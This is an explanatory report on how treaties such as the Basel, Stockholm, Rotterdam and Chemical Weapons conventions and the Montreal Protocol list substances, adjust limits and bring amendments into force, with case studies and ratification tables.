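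The fast negotiation left an important term vague. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond reported in *Basel Convention Recasts the Circular Economy for Plastics* (2019) that several parties and observers had complained of a rushed process with little technical review. The firm advises manufacturers and recyclers, which had money at stake, but the text partly supports the complaint. To qualify under B3011, a load must be "almost free from contamination", and a footnote explains the phrase only by referring governments to national and international specifications. The parties did not update their 2002 technical guidelines on plastic waste until May 2023, more than two years after customs officers had to start applying the phrase.

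The same procedure can run much more slowly. The Basel Convention's *E-waste Amendments* page records that the parties adopted similar entries for electronic waste in June 2022, but the depositary did not circulate them until 1 July 2024. The United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX* (2025) shows that they took effect on 1 January 2025, two and a half years after adoption, for every party except Canada, Israel and New Zealand. Two earlier annex changes, listed in the UK government's *Amendments to the Basel Convention* (2024), each took effect about a year after adoption. The objection period was six months every time, so most of the difference came from how long the depositary took to send the notice. It is therefore useful to find out when the depositary will send it when planning a listing.

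### Effects on a state outside the treaty

The United States is not a party to the Basel Convention, so the new entries could not bind it. They affected its trade anyway, because the convention forbids parties to trade in covered waste with non-parties unless a separate agreement meets certain standards. The new entries extended this existing prohibition to most plastic waste.

In July 2019 Andrew Wheeler, then head of the EPA, wrote to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, asking its members not to adopt the changes (Resource Recycling, 2019). The United States is the only OECD member outside the convention. An existing OECD agreement allows it to trade with other members in waste covered by the convention, an EPA official told Resource Recycling (2020). Sidley's *Overview of the Basel Convention* (2020) describes another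 arrangement that let the United States keep trading non-hazardous plastic waste with Canada.

Most countries outside the OECD had no such agreement with the United States. In 2021, REB News' *Governments refusing waste plastic exports from United States* reported that some of their governments had begun to turn away American plastic waste. EPA's *New International Requirements for Electrical and Electronic Waste* explains that the main US waste statute does not control exports of non-hazardous waste, so the exporter may be breaking no American law. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on the importing country, which has to inspect the container and refuse it.

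A listing can pressure a non-party in this way only if the treaty already restricts trade with non-parties. Without that restriction, adding plastic to the annexes would have had little effect on American exporters.

### How the procedure varies

Other treaties with annexes differ mainly in whether a single government can block a listing and whether it can opt out of one. The last column shows how long a recent example took to go from adoption to entry into force, in completed months.

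| Treaty | Needed for adoption | How a party can stay out | Wait after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention | Consensus, or three quarters of those voting | Object within six months | Plastic waste: 10 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No objection to the executive council's recommendation; otherwise consensus, or two thirds of those voting | It cannot | Novichok agents: 6 |
| Stockholm Convention | Consensus, or three quarters of those voting | Object within a year, or declare on joining that it will opt in | UV-328, a plastics additive: 21 |
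| Rotterdam Convention, list of chemicals | Consensus | It cannot | A 2025 pesticide listing: 5 |

The shortest wait in the table belongs to the Rotterdam Convention, where some proposals have gone almost twenty years without adoption.

### Novichok agents

In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June killed a woman. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban already covered Novichok agents, but they were not on its schedules, the lists of chemicals that parties must declare and open to inspection.

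A party that wants to change the schedules sends a proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who circulates and evaluates it. The organisation's executive council then recommends whether to approve the change. If the council recommends approval and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides at its next session.

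The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the council recommended their proposal on 14 January 2019 and that one party objected. Russia had proposed its own additions in November 2018, and a party objected to the outcome of the council's review of those. The four governments then held talks. According to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), Russia submitted a modified list in September 2019. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019.

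The changes entered into force for all parties in June 2020, 180 days after formal notice. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that no party had to ratify them. An objection under this procedure delays a listing but does not exempt the objector. If the talks had failed, two thirds of those voting could have bound every party. That prospect probably made compromise more attractive, and each side got its own list adopted.

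The convention allows this procedure only for administrative or technical changes, and the conference expressly decided that both proposals met the requirement. The classification matters because a single opposing vote defeats an ordinary amendment to this convention. A proposal to impose a new duty on the parties, rather than add a chemical to the list, would have been hard to present as technical.

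Chemistry World reported that these were the first chemicals added since the convention took effect in 1997, although the Soviet Union had developed Novichok agents during the Cold War. The procedure had been available for more than twenty years before an attack led to a successful proposal.

### Persistent pollutants and the right to opt in

The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that last for years in the environment and build up in living things. Expert reviewers assess each candidate in three stages before the conference considers listing it. This took ten years for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a widely used group. Once the depositary has circulated a listing, parties have a year to object.

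The convention also allows a government to declare, when it joins, that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies them. Eighteen of the 186 parties have such a declaration in force, including China, India, Russia, Canada, Australia and South Korea. The declarations have a reasonable purpose, since they preserve the domestic approval that would be bypassed if a government could be bound by staying silent. Bahrain's declaration expressly refers to ratification under its constitutional rules.

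The United Nations' depositary record, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, shows how many of the eighteen parties had accepted each group of listings by March 2026. The counts include parties that accepted only some of the chemicals in a group.

| Year of adoption | Chemicals | Opt-in parties accepting, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine chemicals | 13 |
| 2011 | Endosulfan, a pesticide | 11 |
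| 2013 | HBCDD, a flame retardant | 9 |
| 2015 | Polychlorinated naphthalenes and two others | 8 |
| 2017 | Short-chain chlorinated paraffins and others | 7 |
| 2019 | Dicofol and PFOA, with changes to an older listing | 5 |
| 2022 | PFHxS, an industrial chemical | 2 |
| 2023 | Methoxychlor, Dechlorane Plus and UV-328 | 0 |

Delay explains part of this decline. China ratified the 2015 and 2017 listings only in March 2023, and Bangladesh accepted the 2009 listings in November 2022, so the later figures will probably rise. Even so, five of the eighteen have accepted none of the 2009 listings. Of those five, Uzbekistan joined only in 2019, but Australia has been a party since 2004. The figures for a single chemical can be lower than those for its group. Only Argentina, Bangladesh and South Korea have accepted the listing of PFOA, a chemical used in firefighting foam and other products.

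Obligations therefore differ from party to party, as they do under the Vienna Convention's default rules. The United States has none because it signed the Stockholm Convention in 2001 but has not ratified it.

The conference also makes listings easier to accept by granting exemptions, although every exemption reduces what the listing achieves. In 2025 it listed the pesticide chlorpyrifos but allowed its continued use against certain pests on certain crops, and against locusts, cattle ticks and termites. When it listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, it granted an exemption until 2041 for paints used to mark ammunition. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record of the negotiations, *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), some participants argued that requesting exemptions late avoids the scientific review. Others replied that their farmers had no proven alternative. Both arguments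 may be right about a particular use.

### Asbestos and the need for consensus

The Rotterdam Convention applies prior informed consent to trade in hazardous chemicals. An addition to Annex III, the list of chemicals that need consent, requires consensus and then binds every party. The convention's opt-out procedure for new annexes does not apply to these additions. One of the 2025 additions entered into force for all parties on 22 October that year, under a decision of the convention's conference.

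Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer. In 2006 the Rotterdam Convention's conference agreed that it met all the criteria for listing, but some parties refused to list it. The objectors in 2011 included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). On another occasion they were Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*. At the most recent meeting, in May 2025, many parties supported listing it and six opposed. The conference will consider it again in Panama City in April 2027.

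In 2025 the conference listed two of the ten candidate chemicals before it. The eight that were blocked included chrysotile, mercury and the weedkiller paraquat, according to an EU account of the meeting published by the Austrian Parliament.

Listing a chemical requires exporters to provide information about it but does not ban it, and importing countries may still accept it. Opponents largely worry about the commercial effects. In 2025 Brazil wanted assurances that UN agencies would not treat a listing as grounds for classifying a pesticide as highly hazardous, because private certification bodies use that classification to ban products. Observers answered that the main certification bodies already regarded the proposed chemicals as hazardous. If they are right, refusing the listing gains the exporter little and deprives importing countries of information.

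The treatment of chlorpyrifos that year shows how much the voting rule can matter. The Stockholm and Rotterdam conferences met in Geneva during the same fortnight. The Stockholm conference agreed on 4 May to eliminate the pesticide, with exemptions. The Rotterdam conference could not agree on the weaker step of requiring consent before countries traded it, because Russia objected. Russia is an opt-in party to the Stockholm Convention, so the new listing did not bind it and it had less reason to resist, whereas a Rotterdam listing would have bound it at once. One case cannot prove that the rule made the difference, but it suggests that a right to stay out can help a stronger measure pass.

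In 2023 some parties tried to get around the lack of consensus on certain chemicals by proposing a new annex for them, which would apply only among the countries that ratified it. Adding the annex required three quarters of the votes, and the proposal fell narrowly short. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed the opposite, removing an item from the agenda if it was still unresolved after three ordinary meetings. Kazakhstan later withdrew the proposal, which would have rewarded the parties blocking consensus.

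### What a listing cannot do

An annex takes effect through a treaty's articles, so it can cover only what the articles already reach. The Basel Convention's articles deal with moving and managing waste. Its parties could use an annex to make exporters obtain consent for shipping mixed plastic waste, but not to limit how much plastic companies produce. Governments have been negotiating a separate treaty on plastic pollution. The Stockholm Convention covers organic pollutants, so its parties could not have listed mercury, which has its own convention. Parties to the London Protocol on dumping at sea could permit carbon storage beneath the seabed through an annex because the articles already covered disposal there.

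The duties written for items already on the list also apply to a newly listed item, whether or not they suit it. A drafter can check whether they do by writing out what each article that refers to the annex would require for the new item. If the articles would require a consent form for something that never crosses a border, or an inspection when there is nothing to inspect, the problem needs a different route.

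Changing an annex can be slow and can raise more than technical questions. The list of disposal operations in Annex IV of the Basel Convention, for example, helps determine what counts as waste. The parties adopted a revision in May 2025 after six years of work. The revised list omits open burning because some feared that including it would make a harmful practice look legitimate, although others wanted it included so that the convention's controls would apply.

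### Signs of failure

An objection from a large producer is a warning, but it may only mean that the government needs more time. In 2014 the European Union objected to listing the flame retardant HBCDD because its own legislation was not ready, and it withdrew the objection in April 2016. Japan's objection to the PFOA listing lasted from November 2020 to February 2025. It helps to ask the objecting government why it objected and when it expects to withdraw the objection, and to find out how much of the substance it makes or uses.

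Objections are more worrying when governments want different terms. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Thailand, Singapore and Ethiopia opted out of the 2023 listing of UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, before it took effect in February 2025. About two months later, Ethiopia asked for an exemption for aircraft adhesives and sealing tape, and the conference reopened the listing to grant one, which it had never done before. Many delegates insisted that this must not set a precedent, but other governments have now seen that a party can opt out and then negotiate.

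When a proposal fails to reach consensus, the best next step depends on whether opposition is shrinking. The Rotterdam conference agreed in 2015 that concentrated formulations of the pesticide fenthion met the criteria, failed to list them at later meetings, and finally did so in 2025 with every party in support. Opposition to chrysotile has not faded in the same way. Some of the objecting governments are different now, but there were still six in 2025. Supporters facing such stable opposition should probably start work on a separate agreement instead of waiting for another meeting.

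A high number of parties can hide gaps in a listing's coverage. The plastic entries applied to 186 states from their first day, but not to the United States. A Stockholm listing automatically covers the 168 parties without opt-in declarations unless they object, but China and India are among those it leaves out. The share of production, use or trade that takes place in countries the listing binds is a better measure of coverage. If that share is small, ten more acceptances from countries that neither make nor use the substance will do little to raise it.

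## Tightening existing limits by adjustment

A listing may not bind the largest producers, because each can opt out by objecting. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure doesn't allow this. The protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. When its parties adjust one of these limits, the change binds every party, including any that voted against it, without ratification. Bélanger and Morin's survey showed that governments rarely agree to such terms.

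### Article 2(9), clause by clause

Article 2(9) of the protocol sets out the adjustment procedure in four clauses in the consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

Clause (a) lists what the parties may adjust, chiefly the limits on production and consumption, including the size and timing of the cuts. The parties may also adjust each substance's ozone-depleting potential, a number for the damage that a tonne does, which they use to measure compliance. A party works out its "calculated level" of production by multiplying the tonnage of each substance by its potential and adding up the results. A party that makes 1,000 tonnes of a substance with a potential of 0.1 and 200 tonnes of one with a potential of 1 has a calculated level of 300. If the parties adjusted the first potential to 0.2, the level would be 400 for the same output.

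Any adjustment must be based on the assessments that Article 6 requires. At least every four years, the parties assess the limits using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. The parties don't have to follow the panels' advice.

Under clause (b), the secretariat must send a proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

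Under clause (c), the parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only if they fail. To pass, a proposal then needs the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing-country parties voting and a majority of the others voting. The first group consists of developing countries whose consumption of the original chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person a year. If 80 developing countries and 40 others vote, a proposal supported by all 80 developing countries and 20 of the others has 100 of the 120 votes but still fails, because 20 out of 40 is not a majority.

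Clause (d) makes the decision binding on all parties. The depositary must notify them at once, and the adjustment enters into force six months later unless the decision sets another date. Governments have those six months to prepare, but they cannot use them to object, as they can use the objection period in the Basel Convention. Article 18 also prohibits reservations, the declarations by which a state excludes part of a treaty when it joins.

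An adjustment can also loosen a limit. In 2007 the parties allowed a small amount of certain chemicals after the phase-out date, but only for servicing existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. The 2018 adjustment extended this allowance to fire protection equipment, rocket engine manufacturing and some treatments for burns.

### Why the voting rule changed

In the original fallback vote, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The 1987 treaty also could not enter into force until its parties accounted for two thirds of world consumption. The early text, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), required a similarly weighted vote to cancel a scheduled 50 per cent cut in one group of chemicals.

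In June 1990 the parties met in London and replaced the consumption test with the two separate majorities. The wording is in *Annex II* (1990), published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which provides the protocol's secretariat. The parties probably made the change because they needed developing countries to join, judging by the debate in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). UNEP's head told the meeting that the 60 parties accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption, but that a hundred UN members had not joined. Two of those, which can only be China and India, were home to more than a third of humanity. Several developing countries complained about how the protocol worked or wanted more money and technology before they accepted its deadlines.

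Under the old rule, a few large consumers could together block any adjustment, while developing countries, which consumed little, needed more than a third of the votes to do so. A government considering membership had reason to worry that others would set its limits. The new rule gave each group a veto, and the same meeting created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs.

The old rule would also have had an odd effect if the parties had measured consumption year by year. Because developed countries had to phase out the original chemicals first, the power to block further cuts would have passed to the countries still using those chemicals.

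The parties changed the voting rule in the London Amendment, which needed ratification. They could not have changed it by adjustment, because a voting rule is not a limit on a chemical.

The parties appear never to have used the fallback vote for an adjustment. They have either postponed the decision or negotiated until nobody objected. In 2005, for example, they deferred a European proposal to adjust the schedule for methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developing countries. The possibility of a vote may still have encouraged compromise, but there is no direct evidence of that.

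### Where adjustment ends and amendment begins

Under Article 2(10), adding or removing a substance requires the ordinary amendment procedure. So does creating a new kind of duty. Birmpili, who headed the secretariat when she wrote *Montreal Protocol at 30* (2018), describes how the parties therefore added gases by amendment and then accelerated the phase-outs by adjustment. They often did both at one meeting. The table lists the changes they could make only by amendment. Its ratification counts come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007), when the protocol had 191 parties.

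| Meeting | Added by amendment | Ratifications by September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | 186 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs, HBFCs, methyl bromide | 178 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for imports and exports | 157 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Bromochloromethane, further controls on HCFCs | 132 |

The parties also adjusted existing limits at each of these meetings, and the adjustments did not need ratification. Eight years after the Beijing meeting, 59 parties had still not ratified the amendment adopted there.

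Adjustment can set a first limit if the ratified text provides for it. In 1992 the parties agreed limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide for developed countries but left the schedules for developing countries open. Article 5 required them to settle these schedules by 1 January 1996 through the adjustment procedure, and they did so in Vienna in 1995. Developing countries that had ratified the 1992 amendment therefore received their first limits on these chemicals by adjustment. Drafters can do the same when the parties agree that a limit is needed but not yet on the figure. This is a lot to ask of a parliament, which has to approve an obligation before anyone knows its size.

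### The faster phase-out of HCFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced the more damaging chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. HCFCs still harm the ozone layer and are strong greenhouse gases. The 2007 adjustment brought their phase-out forward. The figures below, from a comparison by the industry body EFCTC (2007), are cuts in consumption from each group's baseline.

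| Cut required by | Developing countries, before | Developing countries, after | Developed countries, before | Developed countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | None | None | 65% | 75% |
| 2015 | None | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2020 | Freeze only | 35% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 2025 | Freeze only | 67.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 2030 | Freeze only | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2040 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

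For developing countries, the freeze also moved from 2016 to 2013, and the baseline changed from the 2015 level to the average of 2009 and 2010. The 97.5 per cent cut is an average over ten years, and the remainder is for servicing existing equipment. Developed countries already had to cut consumption by 99.5 per cent by 2020, so their consumption limits changed less than Earth Negotiations Bulletin suggested when it described the deal as a ten-year acceleration for both groups. Their main new obligation on consumption was the larger cut in 2010. Their production limits changed much more. Previously they only had to stabilise production from 2004, but the adjustment required them to cut it by 75 per cent by 2010, 90 per cent by 2015 and 100 per cent by 2020, with small allowances for servicing and for developing countries' needs.

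From 2016 to 2039, the old schedule allowed each developing country to consume a total of 24 times its 2015 level. The new schedule allows about 8.7 times its 2009–2010 average over the same years. Even if a country's consumption had not grown between 2010 and 2015, its total allowance fell by about 64 per cent. EPA's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* estimates a similar reduction in developing countries' emissions, about 58 per cent over 30 years.

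The United States submitted its proposal on 14 March 2007, according to EPA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments*, just over six months before the meeting opened on 17 September. There were five other proposals, including one from Argentina and Brazil and others from Mauritania, Mauritius and Micronesia. The parties adopted the adjustment on 21 September. *Protocol van Montreal betreffende stoffen die de ozonlaag afbreken* (2008), published in the Dutch official treaty series Tractatenblad, records that the depositary notified the parties on 14 November and that the adjustment entered into force on 14 May 2008.

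The adjustment took fourteen months from proposal to legal effect. The plastic waste listing under the Basel Convention, which used tacit acceptance, took a little over seventeen, so adjustment was only slightly faster in this comparison. Its main advantage was that no party could opt out. The fourteen months also leave out most of the politics, because a faster phase-out had first come up about six years earlier, when developing countries strongly opposed it.

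Funding did much to change their position. Argentina and Brazil wanted a legal link between the new limits and funding. China, the largest producer of HCFCs and the main opponent of a faster phase-out, was more flexible than some delegates had expected and obtained commitments on funding and alternative technology. The parties also agreed to a later baseline, which many developing countries wanted, in exchange for deeper cuts. In UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*, they agreed that the Multilateral Fund would have "stable and sufficient" money to meet developing countries' agreed extra costs. The adjustment itself contains only the schedules, but the funding promise had a basis in the treaty because Article 10 of the protocol already required the fund to meet the agreed costs of such limits.

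Russia said at the meeting that the new schedule would be difficult to keep to. It was not eligible for money from the fund, but it did not block the decision.

### Gaps in an adjustment that binds everyone

An adjustment can probably change only the limits that a party already has. The protocol doesn't say so explicitly, but a government that has never ratified the amendment on a substance has no limit on it to adjust. Article 4(9) supports this reading by treating such a government as a non-party for trade in that substance. In September 2007, 13 parties had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, which first limited HCFCs, and 59 had not ratified the Beijing Amendment, which extended the limits to production. China, the largest producer, was among the 59 and was still missing from the Dutch list of ratifications in June 2008. On a strict reading, one could have argued that the new production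 cuts did not yet bind it. China told the meeting that it was committed to the targets, so the gap may not have mattered, but a government planning an adjustment should check who has ratified the underlying amendment.

Skipping ratification also gives national officials one less chance to examine the text. In September 2009 the depositary circulated the United Nations' *Proposition de corrections d'ajustements au protocole susmentionné* (2009) to correct the Chinese version, which had the word for consumption in one clause on production. The Netherlands published the adjustment in its treaty series on 16 June 2008, a month after it had become binding. Neither lapse seems to have done any harm, since the first new limit did not apply until 2010. Any treaty that copies this procedure should include a similar interval before new limits apply, especially if companies will have to obey them.

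### How the Kigali Amendment made HFC limits adjustable

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. They were not on the protocol's lists, so the parties needed an amendment to control them. The UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) dates the amendment's adoption to 15 October 2016 and its entry into force to 1 January 2019.

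The amendment put the HFCs in a new annex and added that annex to the definition of a "controlled substance". Article 2(9) applies to controlled substances, so the parties can now adjust the HFC limits too. For example, most developed countries may consume up to 30 per cent of their baseline in each year from 2029 to 2033. A meeting of the parties could reduce that to 20 per cent, and no parliament would have to ratify the reduction. The schedules for developing countries apply expressly "subject to any adjustments". The parties can also adjust the global warming potentials they use to add up different HFCs. To control an HFC that is not in the annex, they would need another amendment.

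UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, which covers adjustments up to 2018, lists none for HFCs. The history of HCFCs suggests that one may come. The parties first limited HCFCs by amendment in 1992, then adjusted the limits in 1995, 2007 and 2018. By the reasoning above, an HFC adjustment would bind only the parties to the Kigali Amendment.

A government that ratifies such an amendment accepts both a schedule and a way of changing it. It should explain this to its parliament at the time, because there may be no later vote. Domestic courts may not enforce an adjustment even if the treaty makes it binding, and a US court has already refused to enforce another kind of decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol.

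### What a copy would need

The argument for copying the procedure is that it binds governments that would otherwise opt out, and does so with their earlier consent. The protocol combines the procedure with several other features, and with only one treaty to study, nobody can confidently separate their effects, so what follows is inference.

Adjustment requires a ratified scope. Binding a state against its will can be justified on the ground that it agreed to this procedure for these substances. That justification would be much weaker if a meeting could add any subject it liked. The scope must also contain something adjustable. The parties can lower a limit set in tonnes, but a duty to "take appropriate measures" gives them no figure to change.

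Funding comes next, at least where poorer parties can block a decision. The 2007 negotiations are good evidence of this, since the main opponent changed its position when it obtained commitments on money and technology. Russia's acceptance shows, though, that not every reluctant party has to be paid. Under the protocol, a developing country that cannot comply because the money has not arrived can notify the secretariat. The other parties may not then start non-compliance procedures against it until they have considered the matter at a meeting.

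Regular assessments probably do more to get governments to revisit limits at a given time than to help them agree. They put the limits back on the agenda and give delegates a common set of facts. In 2007 the technical panel recommended a faster phase-out, and UNEP's *Annex III* (2007), the text of the adjustment, cites the assessments as its basis. Governments still disagreed about whether alternatives were available. Kuwait called acceleration unrealistic, while the European Community replied that alternatives existed for most uses.

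The requirement for two majorities is harder to judge, because the parties have apparently never had to count votes. It may matter most before a state joins, by assuring the state that its group cannot be outvoted. A treaty whose parties divide into different groups, such as producers and importers, would need to require a majority of each of those groups instead.

The right to withdraw supports the argument from consent but gives an objecting state limited practical relief. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, while an adjustment normally enters into force after six months, so the state could be bound for a while even if it gave notice immediately. After leaving, it would face the protocol's bans on trade in controlled substances with non-parties. Those bans may partly explain why the protocol had universal membership by 2018, with 197 parties. A treaty that copied Article 2(9) without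 them would make it easier for an outvoted government to leave.

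## Amending the treaty text and having it ratified

If adjustment cannot cover a new subject or duty, the parties normally have to amend the articles, and each government must then ratify the change. Four amendments adopted since 1995 took between 2 and 24 years to enter into force. Opposition and inattention explain part of that range, as does the wording of the ratification clause, which negotiators control.

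### From proposal to ratification

Treaties differ in the details, but the usual steps are these:

1. A party proposes a text, and the secretariat or depositary sends it to the others.
2. The parties negotiate the text and adopt it, by consensus or by whatever majority the treaty allows.
3. Each government works out what it would have to change at home, seeks its parliament's approval where the constitution requires it, and has any necessary laws passed.
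4. The government deposits an instrument of ratification with the depositary.
5. Once enough parties have done so, a waiting period begins, often 30 or 90 days. The amendment then enters into force for the parties that have ratified it.
6. A party that ratifies later becomes bound after a waiting period of its own.

When no regular meeting of the parties can consider a proposed amendment, its sponsors must first gather support for a conference. On 5 July 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency, depositary of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, circulated amendments to the convention proposed by Austria and 24 other states. By February 2005 a majority of the parties had requested a conference, which met that July.

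Step 3 usually takes the longest. Step 4 is simple, but the depositary is strict about it. According to the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment*, the instrument must identify the amendment and state unambiguously that the government considers itself bound. It must be signed by the head of state, head of government, foreign minister, or someone with full powers from one of them, and an official seal is not enough. It takes effect only when it reaches the UN Secretary-General in New York. A state whose parliament has approved an amendment can therefore remain outside it because nobody has sent the document.

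### Three choices that affect speed

Negotiators have to decide how many ratifications an amendment needs. A fixed number, such as 20, stays the same even if more states join the treaty. A fraction of the parties ensures broader support but takes longer to reach when the treaty has many parties.

If negotiators require a fraction of the parties to ratify an amendment before it takes effect, they need to say whether the fraction is of the parties on the day the amendment is adopted or of the parties when the ratifications are counted.

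The clause should also state whether parties that do not ratify stay under the old text. If they do, a low ratification threshold lets the willing parties start early without binding the others. But if the amendment binds every party once enough have ratified, as under the UN Charter, reluctant governments have good reason to insist on a high threshold.

| Amendment | Adopted | In force | Wait | Ratifications needed | Main causes of the wait |
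|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kigali, on HFCs | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 2 years 2 months | 20 | Start date written into the text |
| Doha, on Kyoto Protocol targets | 8 December 2012 | 31 December 2020 | 8 years | 144, three quarters of the parties | Many of the states needed had no target |
| Nuclear material | 8 July 2005 | 8 May 2016 | 10 years 10 months | 102, two thirds of current parties | New criminal laws and a growing membership |
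| Basel Ban, on waste exports | 22 September 1995 | 5 December 2019 | 24 years 2 months | 66, three quarters of the parties in 1995 | Reluctant exporters and a dispute over counting |

All four leave parties that do not ratify under the old text, so that choice cannot explain the differences between them.

### The Kigali Amendment

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to amend it to cover HFCs, because they could not reinterpret its lists of named chemicals to include them and had no HFC limit to adjust.

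Because HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, the parties also needed a reason for dealing with them in an ozone treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the legal justification came from the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It obliges its parties to protect health and the environment against adverse effects, and allows them to take account of changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. This is a rather indirect basis for a measure aimed mainly at slowing warming, but parties amending a treaty can widen its scope as far as they agree to.

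The practical argument was stronger. The protocol's own phase-outs had pushed companies towards HFCs, and consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016. The protocol's controls on production and consumption also suited HFCs better than the climate treaties' controls on emissions.

Negotiations took seven years, but ratification was fast once the amendment was adopted. The parties set a threshold of 20 ratifications instead of the default of two thirds of the parties. According to the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025), they reached it on 17 November 2017, 13 months after adoption. By the amendment's fixed start date, 65 parties had ratified it. Four large countries ratified later: Russia in October 2020, China in June 2021, India in September 2021 and the United States in October 2022.

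If governments had ratified on the same dates, the amendment would not have reached two thirds of the parties until May 2022. Developed countries' first limits applied from 2019, more than three years before they would have legally bound anyone. Some governments might have ratified sooner if the amendment's entry into force had depended on them, but probably not soon enough to close that gap.

By 18 November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The world's largest economies have all ratified it, and the largest among the 22 parties that have not are probably Iran, Algeria, Kazakhstan, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine. The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

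The amendment's timetable seems to have influenced when governments ratified it. For ten countries, most of them with very hot climates, the first limits don't apply until 2028. India was the first of the ten to ratify, and six others followed between April 2024 and October 2025. Iran, Iraq and Qatar have not ratified. A distant first deadline makes an amendment easier to adopt but also removes a reason to ratify it quickly.

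### The Basel Ban Amendment

The Ban Amendment forbids OECD members, European Union members and Liechtenstein from exporting hazardous waste to other countries. According to the Basel Convention's history of the ban, the parties first agreed to it as a conference decision in March 1994. In September 1995 they adopted it as an amendment, which would give it a firmer legal footing once in force.

The parties then disagreed about when the amendment would enter into force. Article 17(5) of the convention requires acceptance by "at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them". Taken literally, the phrase is circular, because every party that has accepted an amendment has accepted it. There were two workable readings. The fixed time approach required acceptance by three quarters of those that were parties when the conference adopted the amendment, while the current time approach required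 acceptance by three quarters of all parties at the time of counting.

In March 2004 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, which advises the depositary, chose the current time approach. Its advice, published by the Basel Convention's secretariat, follows the Secretary-General's usual practice for unclear clauses. The convention then had 159 parties, so the amendment needed 120 acceptances, and the depositary would have to recalculate that number whenever another state joined. Two months later the office added that neither the clause nor its negotiating history helped resolve the ambiguity.

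Campaigners disagreed. *Intervention BAN Amendment*, a statement to the parties, argued that they had assumed the fixed time approach for years and that nobody had imagined any other until the question of ambiguity arose. It also relied on Norway and the European Union's point that the parties are the masters of the convention. The Office of Legal Affairs agreed on this point, writing in February 2007 that the depositary's position applied only where the parties had not made their will clear, and that it would follow any interpretation they formally agreed.

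The office also thought that an interpreter could take account of a decision the parties reached by majority vote. The later whaling judgment required the agreement of all parties, so an interpretation that some parties had voted against would have been open to challenge.

After several meetings failed to settle the matter, Indonesia and Switzerland organised talks among interested countries, and in 2011 the conference adopted the fixed time approach. In its decision, reproduced in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*, the conference also stated that the interpretation does not affect other environmental treaties or compel anyone to ratify the ban. Both assurances probably made it easier for reluctant governments to agree. Because of the first, parties to another treaty with an unclear clause cannot rely on the Basel decision and would have to agree on their own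 interpretation.

The amendment now needed ratifications from 66 of the treaty's 87 parties as of September 1995. In an undated tally after the decision, the Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box* listed 51. Croatia deposited the last ratification needed on 6 September 2019. Reaching even this easier target took another eight years, so the dispute over counting explains only part of the delay.

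### How a growing membership moves the threshold

The Ban Amendment's figures show how much depended on the 2011 decision. Each target below is three quarters of the relevant membership, rounded up.

| Date | Parties | Target from current membership | Target from 1995 membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | 87 | 66 | 66 |
| March 2004 | 159 | 120 | 66 |
| September 2019 | 187 | 141 | 66 |
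| April 2026 | 191 | 144 | 66 |

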